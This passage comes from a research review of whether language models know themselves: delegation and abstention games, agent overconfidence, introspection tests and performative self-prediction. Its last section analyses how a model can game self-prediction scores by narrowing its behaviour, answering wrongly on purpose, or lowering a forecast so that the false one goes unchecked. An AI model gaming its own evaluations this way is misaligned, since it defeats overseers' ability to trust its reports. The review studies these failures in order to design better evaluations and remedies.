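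Suppose the ten-question model has a teammate who gets 60% of all questions right. The team averages six right answers whether the model answers everything or delegates everything. If the model answers the five easy questions and delegates the five hard ones, the average rises to 7.5, with 4.5 from the model and 3 from the teammate. A team can therefore beat its better player only if the model has some idea of which questions it is more likely to get right.

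Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of scientific and factual questions, letting each model answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team outscored its better player on any set, by 5.4 percentage points on difficult science questions and 8.6 points on short factual ones. Most teams scored well below their better player, partly because some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record.

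His main measure is more lenient. He recorded whether each model got a question right in a separate test and calculated how strongly this predicted its decision to answer or delegate. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty, including topic, answer type, question length and, for science questions, how hard people had rated them. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The partial correlation would be 0 if delegation reflected only these cues and 1 if it followed past success perfectly.

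Many models had correlations reliably above zero, and newer models tended to have higher ones, but the highest was only 0.3. Past success is a crude indicator of confidence, since a model can guess correctly or make a mistake on something it usually gets right. When Ackerman used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities instead, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

Visible cues often predicted delegation at least as well as these measures did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were linked to it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions.

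An outside observer could also predict some of the choices. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the game, describes a version that also marked the model's own earlier answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the record that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had seen and guessed which new questions Sonnet would get right. Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal states, but its guesses helped predict which questions Sonnet delegated. Sonnet's own past success still predicted its choices after the analysis controlled for Gemini's guesses and other cues.

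A strong candidate answer might also simply crowd out the option to delegate, without the model assessing its confidence. Ackerman tested this by having several models first choose whether to answer or delegate, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained. He couldn't rule out that training had taught some models which types of question they are bad at. The game did reduce the influence of visible cues, which were more closely related to stated confidence than to delegation.

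### Changing an answer without seeing it

Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, checks whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test again. The prompt says its previous answer was wrong, whether or not that is true, and asks for a different one without showing the original. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

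Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a version with a neutral prompt stating that the response was lost in transmission. If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, or half. The best models also reached about half. Picking one of four options at random would change the answer 75% of the time, and all the models changed theirs much less often.

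A model can also change its answers more often without self-knowledge, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choice noisier. Ackerman ruled out random choice because, on questions they had originally got wrong, the models that changed more often still did better than chance. If a model picked implausible options, it would not favour the answer it had ranked second in the original test. If it added noise, its answer probabilities would be more spread out than before. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

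These checks don't exclude reasoning that would work as well for someone else's answer. A person who hears that another student got a question wrong would also avoid the most tempting option and choose the next best. A model could do the same without knowing that the wrong answer was its own.

### When is it worth answering?

Developers need to know whether a model will abstain when errors have serious consequences. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much as the stated penalty for an error rose. A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned none, so with a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile if confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold rises from 9% at the lowest penalty, 0.1 points, to 99% at the highest, 100 points. Confidence should stay the same, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

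Telling the models to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference. The prompts gave the points but not the threshold, so the models may have failed to work it out, or may have worked it out and answered anyway.

The penalty for wrong answers determines how much such a test reveals about self-knowledge. The table gives the expected total score for the model with ten questions, which has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one.

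| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Answer everything | Answer only easy questions | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 19 | 95% | −70 | −5 | 0 |

A model gets the best possible score by always answering under the low penalty, because even the hard questions are worth answering, and by always abstaining under the high penalty, because even the easy ones aren't worth the risk. Telling easy questions from hard ones brings no advantage in either case. If the evaluator sets the threshold at the model's overall accuracy, always answering and always abstaining both have an expected score of zero, and the model can do better only by choosing which questions to answer.

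Wang and colleagues' results include both extremes. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models had negative average scores, so never answering would have scored better. The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if a program had made the best decision for each confidence it stated. Every score improved but stayed below zero. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, at −0.004 on a scale that divides the points by 1 + λ. Its stated confidence averaged about 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering, so the program almost certainly reached this score by abstaining nearly every time.

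On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model Gemma-3n stated an average confidence of 99.7%. Its decisions matched the best policy for its stated confidence 99.3% of the time, because a model that claims to be certain should always answer. But it got about 15% of the problems wrong, and its average score was negative when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more. A model can therefore also make its decisions agree with its stated confidence trivially, by claiming certainty and answering everything.

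### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step should be the probability that the whole task will succeed. A single step often has no clear right answer, because several routes can lead to the goal.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked other copies of the same model for the probability of success. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, while another reviewed the finished work.

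| Model | Actual success | Predicted after reviewing the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reviewing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were heavily overconfident and hardly better than chance at separating successes from failures. Seeing the finished work didn't improve the predictions and may have made them worse, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracted the reviewer from how hard the task was.

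Calibration improved in two situations, but not always because the predictions became more informative. In one, a copy of the model checked on the work in progress, and its confidence usually fell as the task went on. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate dropped from 67% to 47%, and its ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19. Its AUROC stayed at 0.53 because confidence fell just as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

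Calibration also improved when the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones. A formula that rescales the original estimates could therefore produce the same improvement, and it achieved a much lower ECE. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests it had found some real bugs, but this difference could be due to chance.

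Overconfidence also appears in agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models and found that they predicted near-complete success before starting and lowered their forecasts as they worked. Their judgements of the outcome were more accurate after the task than before it, but their confidence in those judgements also rose, leaving an expected calibration error (ECE) between 9% and 35%.

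Agents that search the web can judge whether their answers are right much better once they have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models on three sets of research questions. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with no more than 0.60 halfway through and less than 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining confidence with measures based on output probabilities didn't help.

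Li and colleagues attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, so an early report may concern a line with no bearing on the final answer. On the BrowseComp questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. Across all three sets, confidence predicted the outcome much better after the last switch than before it. Using the final confidence to decide whether to start again worked better than stopping runs partway. The final confidence may still depend on public cues, since anyone who reads the search record can often see whether the agent found a page that settles the question.

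The number of steps taken so far is one such cue, because long runs often fail. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each agent's confidence with a forecast based on the step count alone in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They used 300 questions that require searching for facts and a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

On the factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence separated successes from failures better than the step count did, but was much worse calibrated. For the older Qwen2.5-32B, the comparison was inconclusive. On the household tasks, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755, while Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had only 0.533. This model was 12 points underconfident over the first ten steps and 42 points overconfident over the last ten. A single calibration figure for the whole run would not show this reversal.

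Llama-3.1-8B did worse still on the household tasks. Its AUROC was 0.293, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Lin and colleagues then recalibrated its reports with a method that could adjust the numbers but not reverse their order. The calibration error fell from 0.650 to 0.000 and the Brier score from 0.595 to 0.098. The recalibration had changed nearly every report to almost exactly the success rate, which is 11% when longer runs count for more, so a constant forecast of that rate has the same Brier score.

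## What does it show if a model predicts itself better than others can?

A model may distinguish easy questions from hard ones by using cues anyone could see. To show that the model has information about itself in particular, an evaluator needs to compare the model's predictions with an outsider's.

Psychologists have made the same comparison in people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which both subjects and outside observers guessed which word lists had influenced the subjects' answers. The observers' guesses closely matched the subjects' guesses, but not the words' actual effects. The subjects seemed to be applying the same common-sense theories as everyone else, rather than observing their own minds.

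### What the outsider may use

Binder and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not. A model that says "I am GPT-4o" probably fails this test, because its developers are likely to have put its name in the training data or the prompt. A model that says "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might pass, unless it saw many corrections of its own mistakes in training.

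This definition, taken literally, would exclude almost everything, because an outsider with all of a model's training data and enough computing power could train a close copy and run it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a process as introspection if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

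That definition also needs a restriction when the model predicts its own output. An outsider who can run the model on the same prompt can learn the output with about as much computation as it takes to ask the model for a prediction. The comparison is therefore useful only if the outsider must predict the output without running the model on that prompt, perhaps after studying its behaviour on others. A model has privileged access, then, if it has information about itself that is unavailable to an outsider with the same public evidence and no more computation.

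Experimenters can test only the observers they think of, so they can never fully establish that a model predicts itself better than every process that uses equally little computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) contrasts this strict requirement with Binder and colleagues' comparison, which uses one outside model. On the introspection tests that the paper examines, a linear classifier given only the numerical codes for the input words does as well as the model.

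### Guessing one's own temperature

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it picks unlikely words more often. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan had Gemini write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had in turn led to the answer.

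Song and colleagues object that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

They repeated the test with two GPT and two Gemini models, asking for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second study, other models read the prompt and the sentence and judged the temperature used to generate it. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the other models, and neither group did better than chance.

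A tie at chance is weaker evidence than a tie at high accuracy, because it may only mean that one sentence reveals too little. Still, the models that wrote the sentences had a possible advantage. A model calculates how likely each word is before the temperature is applied, so it could check whether the words in its sentence were ones it would normally have chosen, while an outside model can only estimate this. The four models showed no sign of using such information.

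### Llama against GPT-4o

In the founding 2024 experiment, Binder and colleagues gave the outsider a better chance by training it on the target's behaviour. They finetuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 questions about its own outputs, then finetuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's. They also did the reverse, with GPT-4o as the target.

Each question was about a property of the output, such as its second character. The models had to answer immediately, so they couldn't write out the output and inspect it. The training prompts came from six sources, including Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, and the test prompts came from six others, including lists of animals and exam questions.

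Before this training, the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. The table shows how well the trained models predicted themselves and each other.

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by Llama 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

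Averaged across the table, the models were right 49% of the time about themselves and 34% about each other. This advantage of about 15 points doesn't come from GPT-4o being the weaker predictor, which would have made it less accurate than Llama in both rows, or from Llama being easier to predict, which would have made both models do better on Llama.

Too little training probably doesn't explain the outsider's lower accuracy, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4, a model from the same company, levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, predicted itself only 0.8 points more accurately than outsiders did.

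A model can pass on one of the properties, the first word of the output, by ignoring the question and responding to the prompt. This does not work for properties such as the second character, and the self-prediction advantage appeared for most of the properties and datasets.

The trained models also had information about how often they would give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues compared these frequencies over 20 runs of each prompt. For the second letter of Llama's animal names, the average gap between forecast and behaviour was 23.0 points before training, 8.7 after Llama was trained on its own behaviour, and 21.3 when the trained GPT-4o made the forecasts.

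This is striking because the training examples gave only the model's most likely answer and no frequencies. A constant forecast could not have achieved a small gap, because the cases were grouped by the model's actual behaviour rather than by its forecast. For some other properties, however, Llama's forecasts were no closer to Llama's behaviour than GPT-4o's were.

### How similar is the observer?

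Another weakness of the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o is that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. If models generally predict similar models better, each will predict itself best without any special access to its own workings. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training.

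The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model assigns each sentence a probability, which directly shows the one it is more likely to write. The researchers also asked the models questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

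The researchers found no such effect. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities about as well as those of its close relatives, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. After controlling for how similar two models' probabilities were, the researchers found that models predicted themselves slightly worse than that similarity would suggest. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

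This result is limited because the correlation between answers and probabilities in the grammar experiment never exceeded 0.25, so there was little self-knowledge of any kind to detect. Models that differed only in their random starting point also had nearly the same probabilities, so even perfect introspection would have made a model only slightly better at predicting itself than the other model was. But the advantage also didn't appear in a fairer comparison, between models in the same family with less similar probabilities.

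The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues tested models without training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before they received it. But the grammar study shows that an advantage over a dissimilar observer is ambiguous.

Binder and colleagues also compared a model with a very close relative, an earlier version of itself. They finetuned GPT-4o, already trained in self-prediction, on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, which changed its behaviour. This finetuning included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

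Finetuning can also make a model's answers less varied and therefore easier to predict, a problem discussed in the next section. Binder and colleagues controlled for this by resampling the test prompts so that the answers were equally varied before and after the change. The model still predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. He attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, and doesn't think it shows that models are aware of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model can extract the second letter of the answer it is already computing without representing that computation as its own.

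How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants accurate forecasts can use them even if the model produces them by starting to do the task. Someone who wants to know whether a model can observe its own states needs other evidence, such as the experiments on activations described in a later section.

### Predicting oneself without training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports more positive results for models with no special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items across four tasks. In the first, a model predicts a particular word of its response. In the second, it predicts what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing. In the third, it identifies which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote. In the fourth, it writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself must guess a secret word.

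The researchers also had other models make the same predictions about each model. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. Scores on the four tasks weren't correlated.

| Model | Word of response | Decision after reasoning | Original prompt | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% | 60.7% | 91.4% |
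| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% | 42.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% | 36.3% | 94.5% |

The advantage is weak evidence of privileged access, because the researchers didn't train the outside models on the target's behaviour or match them to the target for similarity. In Binder and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPT-4o was trained on thousands of examples of Llama's outputs. The clue task adds little evidence, since every model scored above 90% and a good clue would help any guesser. The word task includes predicting the first word of the response, which a model can get right by starting to answer.

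The dilemma task seems more demanding, since the model has to predict the result of reasoning it hasn't yet done. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its eventual decision than its immediate answers were. But hedging could have the same effect. Suppose a model immediately gives option A a 95% probability, but gives it only 60% after reasoning. By KL divergence, the measure Naphade and colleagues used, the immediate answer is off by 0.56, while a forecast of 50% is off by only 0.02. If asking for a forecast merely makes a model more cautious, its score will improve without any foresight. Comparing the model's forecasts with a constant 50% would help to distinguish the two explanations.

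### Do a model's states predict its own success?

A model might contain information about itself that it never reports. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the question alone. Some probes used that model's activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. If the model has privileged information about its chances of answering correctly, the probes that use its own activations should do better.

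Across full sets of factual and mathematical questions, it had no consistent advantage. The researchers suspected this was because the models succeeded and failed on the same questions about 75% to 80% of the time. Signs that one model will succeed therefore also help predict whether another will.

They then tested the probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. On three sets of factual questions, probes of the model's own activations now did slightly better for all three models in the main experiment. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall a fact. There was still no advantage on mathematics.

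The effect is small. When the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, the probe of Gemma-2-9B's own activations had an average AUROC of about 0.53 on one set of trivia questions, while the best outside probe had an average of about 0.50, which is chance.

Testing only on disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Suppose the outside model's activations show whether it recognises the person a question is about. Questions about famous people are easier for all models, so the probe learns in training to predict that the target model will succeed when the outside model recognises the person. But on the selected questions, the target fails whenever the outside model succeeds, so this recognition tends to lead the probe to the wrong prediction.

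Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the selected questions are simply harder. They argue that harder questions should affect all probes equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell more. But a misleading signal in the outside probes would have the same result. The outside model's activations can mislead in this way only if they contain information specific to that model's own success, so the finding still suggests that some models have such information, but the size of the advantage is probably exaggerated. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model can use the information when someone asks how confident it is.

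### What a model can work out at once

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models predict their own behavior by self-simulation. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might work out in its middle layers that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the "u" in later layers. Self-simulation could also explain why the models' predictions reflected how often they gave each answer.

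If this is right, the advantage should disappear when a model can't work out its behaviour in a single pass through its layers. Several results fit this. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of a response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. They also failed to predict whether their answers would be correct.

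Predicting whether it will give in to pressure also requires a model to foresee more than its next few words. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o trained on the same task was right 76.5% of the time. Both models therefore learned something about Llama's behaviour, but Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting it.

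Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found the same for a wider range of behaviour in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They collected cases in which a model did something unexpected and tested which changes to the prompt would prevent it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short program does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such changes on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did itself.

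Blandfort and Pawar found a similar result for rates of behaviour across many situations. Models' forecasts correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. After models saw their own past rates, their forecasts of their other rates correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, while an outside model that read the same record reached 0.28.

Such a result means little if all models behave alike, because then there is nothing specific to each model for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in how hard models find different subjects is specific to the individual model. The figure is about 97% on some tests of whether agents follow policies, so it is more informative that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour there. But the models saw only the opening situation of these long tasks, which may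 not have been enough information for a forecast. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to report a property of its next response because it computes that property in a single pass, but that no single pass contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations.

The same explanation may account for the difference between factual and mathematical questions in Ashuach and colleagues' study. By the end of a factual question, a model may already have recalled the answer or failed to, but its success on a mathematics problem depends partly on steps it hasn't yet written. Ashuach and colleagues suggest instead that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can see.

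Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their successful tasks have no practical use, since anyone who wants the second letter of Llama's output can run Llama. Developers would benefit more from forecasts of behaviour that is expensive or dangerous to test. In the tests closest to this need, which cover user pressure, changes to prompts and rates of behaviour, outside models have predicted a model's behaviour about as well as the model itself or better.

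## Can a model pass by making itself predictable?

A model that forecasts its own behaviour produces both the forecast and the outcome, whereas a weather forecaster cannot change the weather. The model's forecast may be right because it knows what it would do or because its behaviour has become easy to forecast, and the usual scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Moving the outcome

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability t and forecasts a "yes" with probability q. By the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be strictly proper, its expected penalty is

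(q − t)² + t(1 − t)

If t is fixed, the best forecast is still q = t. If training can also change t, the model can reduce the penalty to its minimum of zero, but only by always giving the same answer and forecasting that answer with certainty.

| Chance of "yes" | Forecast | (q − t)² | t(1 − t) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
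| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that forecasts a 70% chance of saying "yes" and then always says "yes" is off by 30 points, yet its penalty is less than half that of a model that makes the same forecast and says "yes" exactly 70% of the time. If q is the forecast and t is the actual rate of "yes", the penalty is q² + t(1 − 2q), which is linear in t for a fixed q. Whenever q is above 50%, saying "yes" more often lowers the penalty, even after t exceeds q.

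The term t(1 − t) also let a model improve its score by answering questions wrongly on purpose. A reward for correctness can prevent this, but it often can't be used here, because tasks such as naming an animal or continuing a sentence have no correct answer. Counting matches between predicted and actual answers doesn't help either, since a model can match every time by always giving the same answer and predicting it.

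### How behaviour comes to fit the forecast

Training can make a model's behaviour less varied even when it doesn't reward accurate forecasts. *Self-CTRL*, which trains a model's behaviour and explanations to agree, included a comparison run that rewarded responses the model judged consistent with its own values. The model made these judgements without being shown any stated rule. An outside predictor's accuracy rose by 8.5 points, more than when training matched behaviour to stated rules.

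Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models become more predictable when finetuned to predict themselves. They predicted each model's behaviour from the average behaviour of other models, and checked whether these predictions improved along with the model's self-reports. On a test of demographic bias in decisions, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after finetuning on its own rates of behaviour. The correlation between the other models' average and Llama's behaviour also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical, so only 0.09 of the gain was specific to self-report. For Gemma-4-31B, the specific gain was 0.29 out of 0.41. When they instead finetuned Llama on the kind of question Binder and colleagues used, increased predictability accounted for the entire gain on this test. Subtracting one change in correlation from the other is a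 rough correction. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets a specific gain of 0.14, although the correlation for its self-reports rose by only 0.04, because the correlation for the other models' average fell.

A forecast can also influence behaviour directly if it stays in the model's context, the text it receives as input. If a model predicts that it would choose Lisbon and the evaluator then asks it to choose a city in the same conversation, it will probably answer "Lisbon" again, and the match shows only that the model can use its earlier reply.

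Finally, a model may deliberately act to match an earlier forecast. An agent that keeps notes might read its forecast that it would ask before deleting files, and ask because of that forecast. Even without notes, a capable model might work out what it would have forecast and do that. People can do this too. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied workers who are paid to forecast their own actions, such as when they will photograph a certain place. Under a strictly proper score, a worker's best forecast is one that she then fulfils through her own choices. If she doesn't mind whether she goes at nine or ten, she can forecast nine with certainty and go at nine.

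### Fixed points

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) analyses forecasts that affect their outcomes. Let f(p) be the probability of an event after someone forecasts it with probability p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, but there is none for a model that always does the opposite of what it forecast as more likely.

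In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But if the AI forecasts a run with certainty, the probability of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054, the lowest possible. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and nearly guarantees a run.

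Weaker influence has a similar effect. Suppose a model would say "yes" 60% of the time without forecasting, and that making a forecast moves its behaviour 40% of the way towards that forecast. The only forecast that matches the resulting behaviour is 60%, which has a penalty of 0.24. If the model forecasts 80%, it says "yes" 68% of the time and its penalty falls to 0.232.

A strictly proper score doesn't prevent this, because a small error in the forecast adds very little to the penalty. If the model forecasts 61% instead of 60%, the gap between forecast and behaviour adds about 0.00004. But its behaviour also moves to 60.4%, which is slightly more predictable and lowers the penalty by about 0.0008. Under the Brier score, this first small step lowers the total penalty unless the fixed point is at 50%, where t(1 − t) is flat, or at 0% or 100%, where the penalty is already zero.

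Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper score and every fixed point other than certainty, there is some form of influence under which that is the only fixed point and another report scores better. They also showed that if the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the highest-scoring report is a fixed point other than certainty is zero.

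The misreport is limited, though. Suppose that changing the forecast by one point changes the outcome's probability by at most α points. Under the Brier score, the best report then differs from the resulting probability by at most α times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points, which is the gap between 80% and 68%. If α is below 1, the best report differs from the fixed point by at most α/(1 − α) times its distance from 50%, which is 20 points here. With an α of 0.1, the best report is at most five points from the resulting probability.

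### Designing a score for such forecasts

For other proper scores, the misreport is at most α times the slope of G divided by its curvature, where G is the curve that gives an honest reporter's expected score. A designer can shrink this limit by choosing a curve with high curvature relative to its slope. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/K, so the misreport is at most α/K. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can therefore bring the best report as close as they like to a fixed point by increasing K.

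But keeping the misreport within one point when α is 0.4 requires a K of 40, and the penalty for the same small error is then nearly 800 times as large near 67% as near 50%. A model trained on this score might learn little about forecasts near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any score with this kind of accuracy has penalties that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two outcomes, if there are several fixed points, the score still favours the highest or the lowest.

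*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers audits, which fine a forecaster more, on average, the further the report is from the truth. Adding audits to a strictly proper score reduces the misreport but doesn't eliminate it unless the true probability is 50%. Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens and rely on the audit alone, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable.

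The audit needs independent evidence of the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose a fine on an algorithm. He also defines the true probability as the probability before the forecast had any influence, which is debatable. In one of his models, confident forecasts make outcomes less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. After an "honest" forecast of 90%, the candidate then has a 64% chance of winning.

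### Remedies

An evaluator can save a frozen copy of the model before training the model to forecast, then score the forecasts against the copy's behaviour. Later training cannot reduce the copy's variety, and the copy cannot follow a forecast it has never been given. This blocks all three routes, except for habits the model already had when the evaluator saved the copy, such as giving the most obvious answer whenever a prompt looks like a test.

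However, the trained model's forecasts describe the copy, and the trained model may behave differently from it. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often models endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". One round of finetuning shifted this difference by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B, but by 0.04 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer who wants to release the trained model must therefore measure its behaviour again.

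The developer can also repeat the process, each time training the forecasts on newly measured behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, because each step treats the behaviour as given. In the 60% example, a model that starts by forecasting 80% would move to 68%, then 63%, then 61%, approaching 60%. The result can depend on the starting forecast. In the bank example, the process ends at 10% if it starts at 30%, and at 90% if it starts at 70%.

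An easier safeguard is to ask for the forecast in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another, so that the model cannot simply carry out a forecast it has just read. The model could still see the forecast if the conversations share notes or memory. Even if they don't, it could work out what it would have forecast and act on that. Separate conversations also don't prevent training from making the model easier to predict by narrowing its behaviour.

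The evaluator must also choose the test prompts without looking at the forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a proper score can fail even when the forecast cannot affect behaviour within a given situation, because the forecast may still affect which situation arises. Suppose a model would break a rule 50% of the time on prompt A and 25% of the time on prompt B, and the evaluator runs only the prompt with the higher forecast. If the model forecasts honestly, the evaluator tests A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the model lowers its forecast for A to 20%, the evaluator tests B and never checks the false forecast, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19.

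When the score serves as a training reward, developers can apply it only to the forecasts. *Self-CTRL* did this with a model that learned to imitate tosses of 100 biased coins and then to state each coin's bias. The training rewarded only the stated biases, and an additional term kept the simulated tosses close to the original ones. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between stated and simulated biases (R²) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A constant forecast can't explain the improvement, because stating the average bias for every coin would have scored zero.

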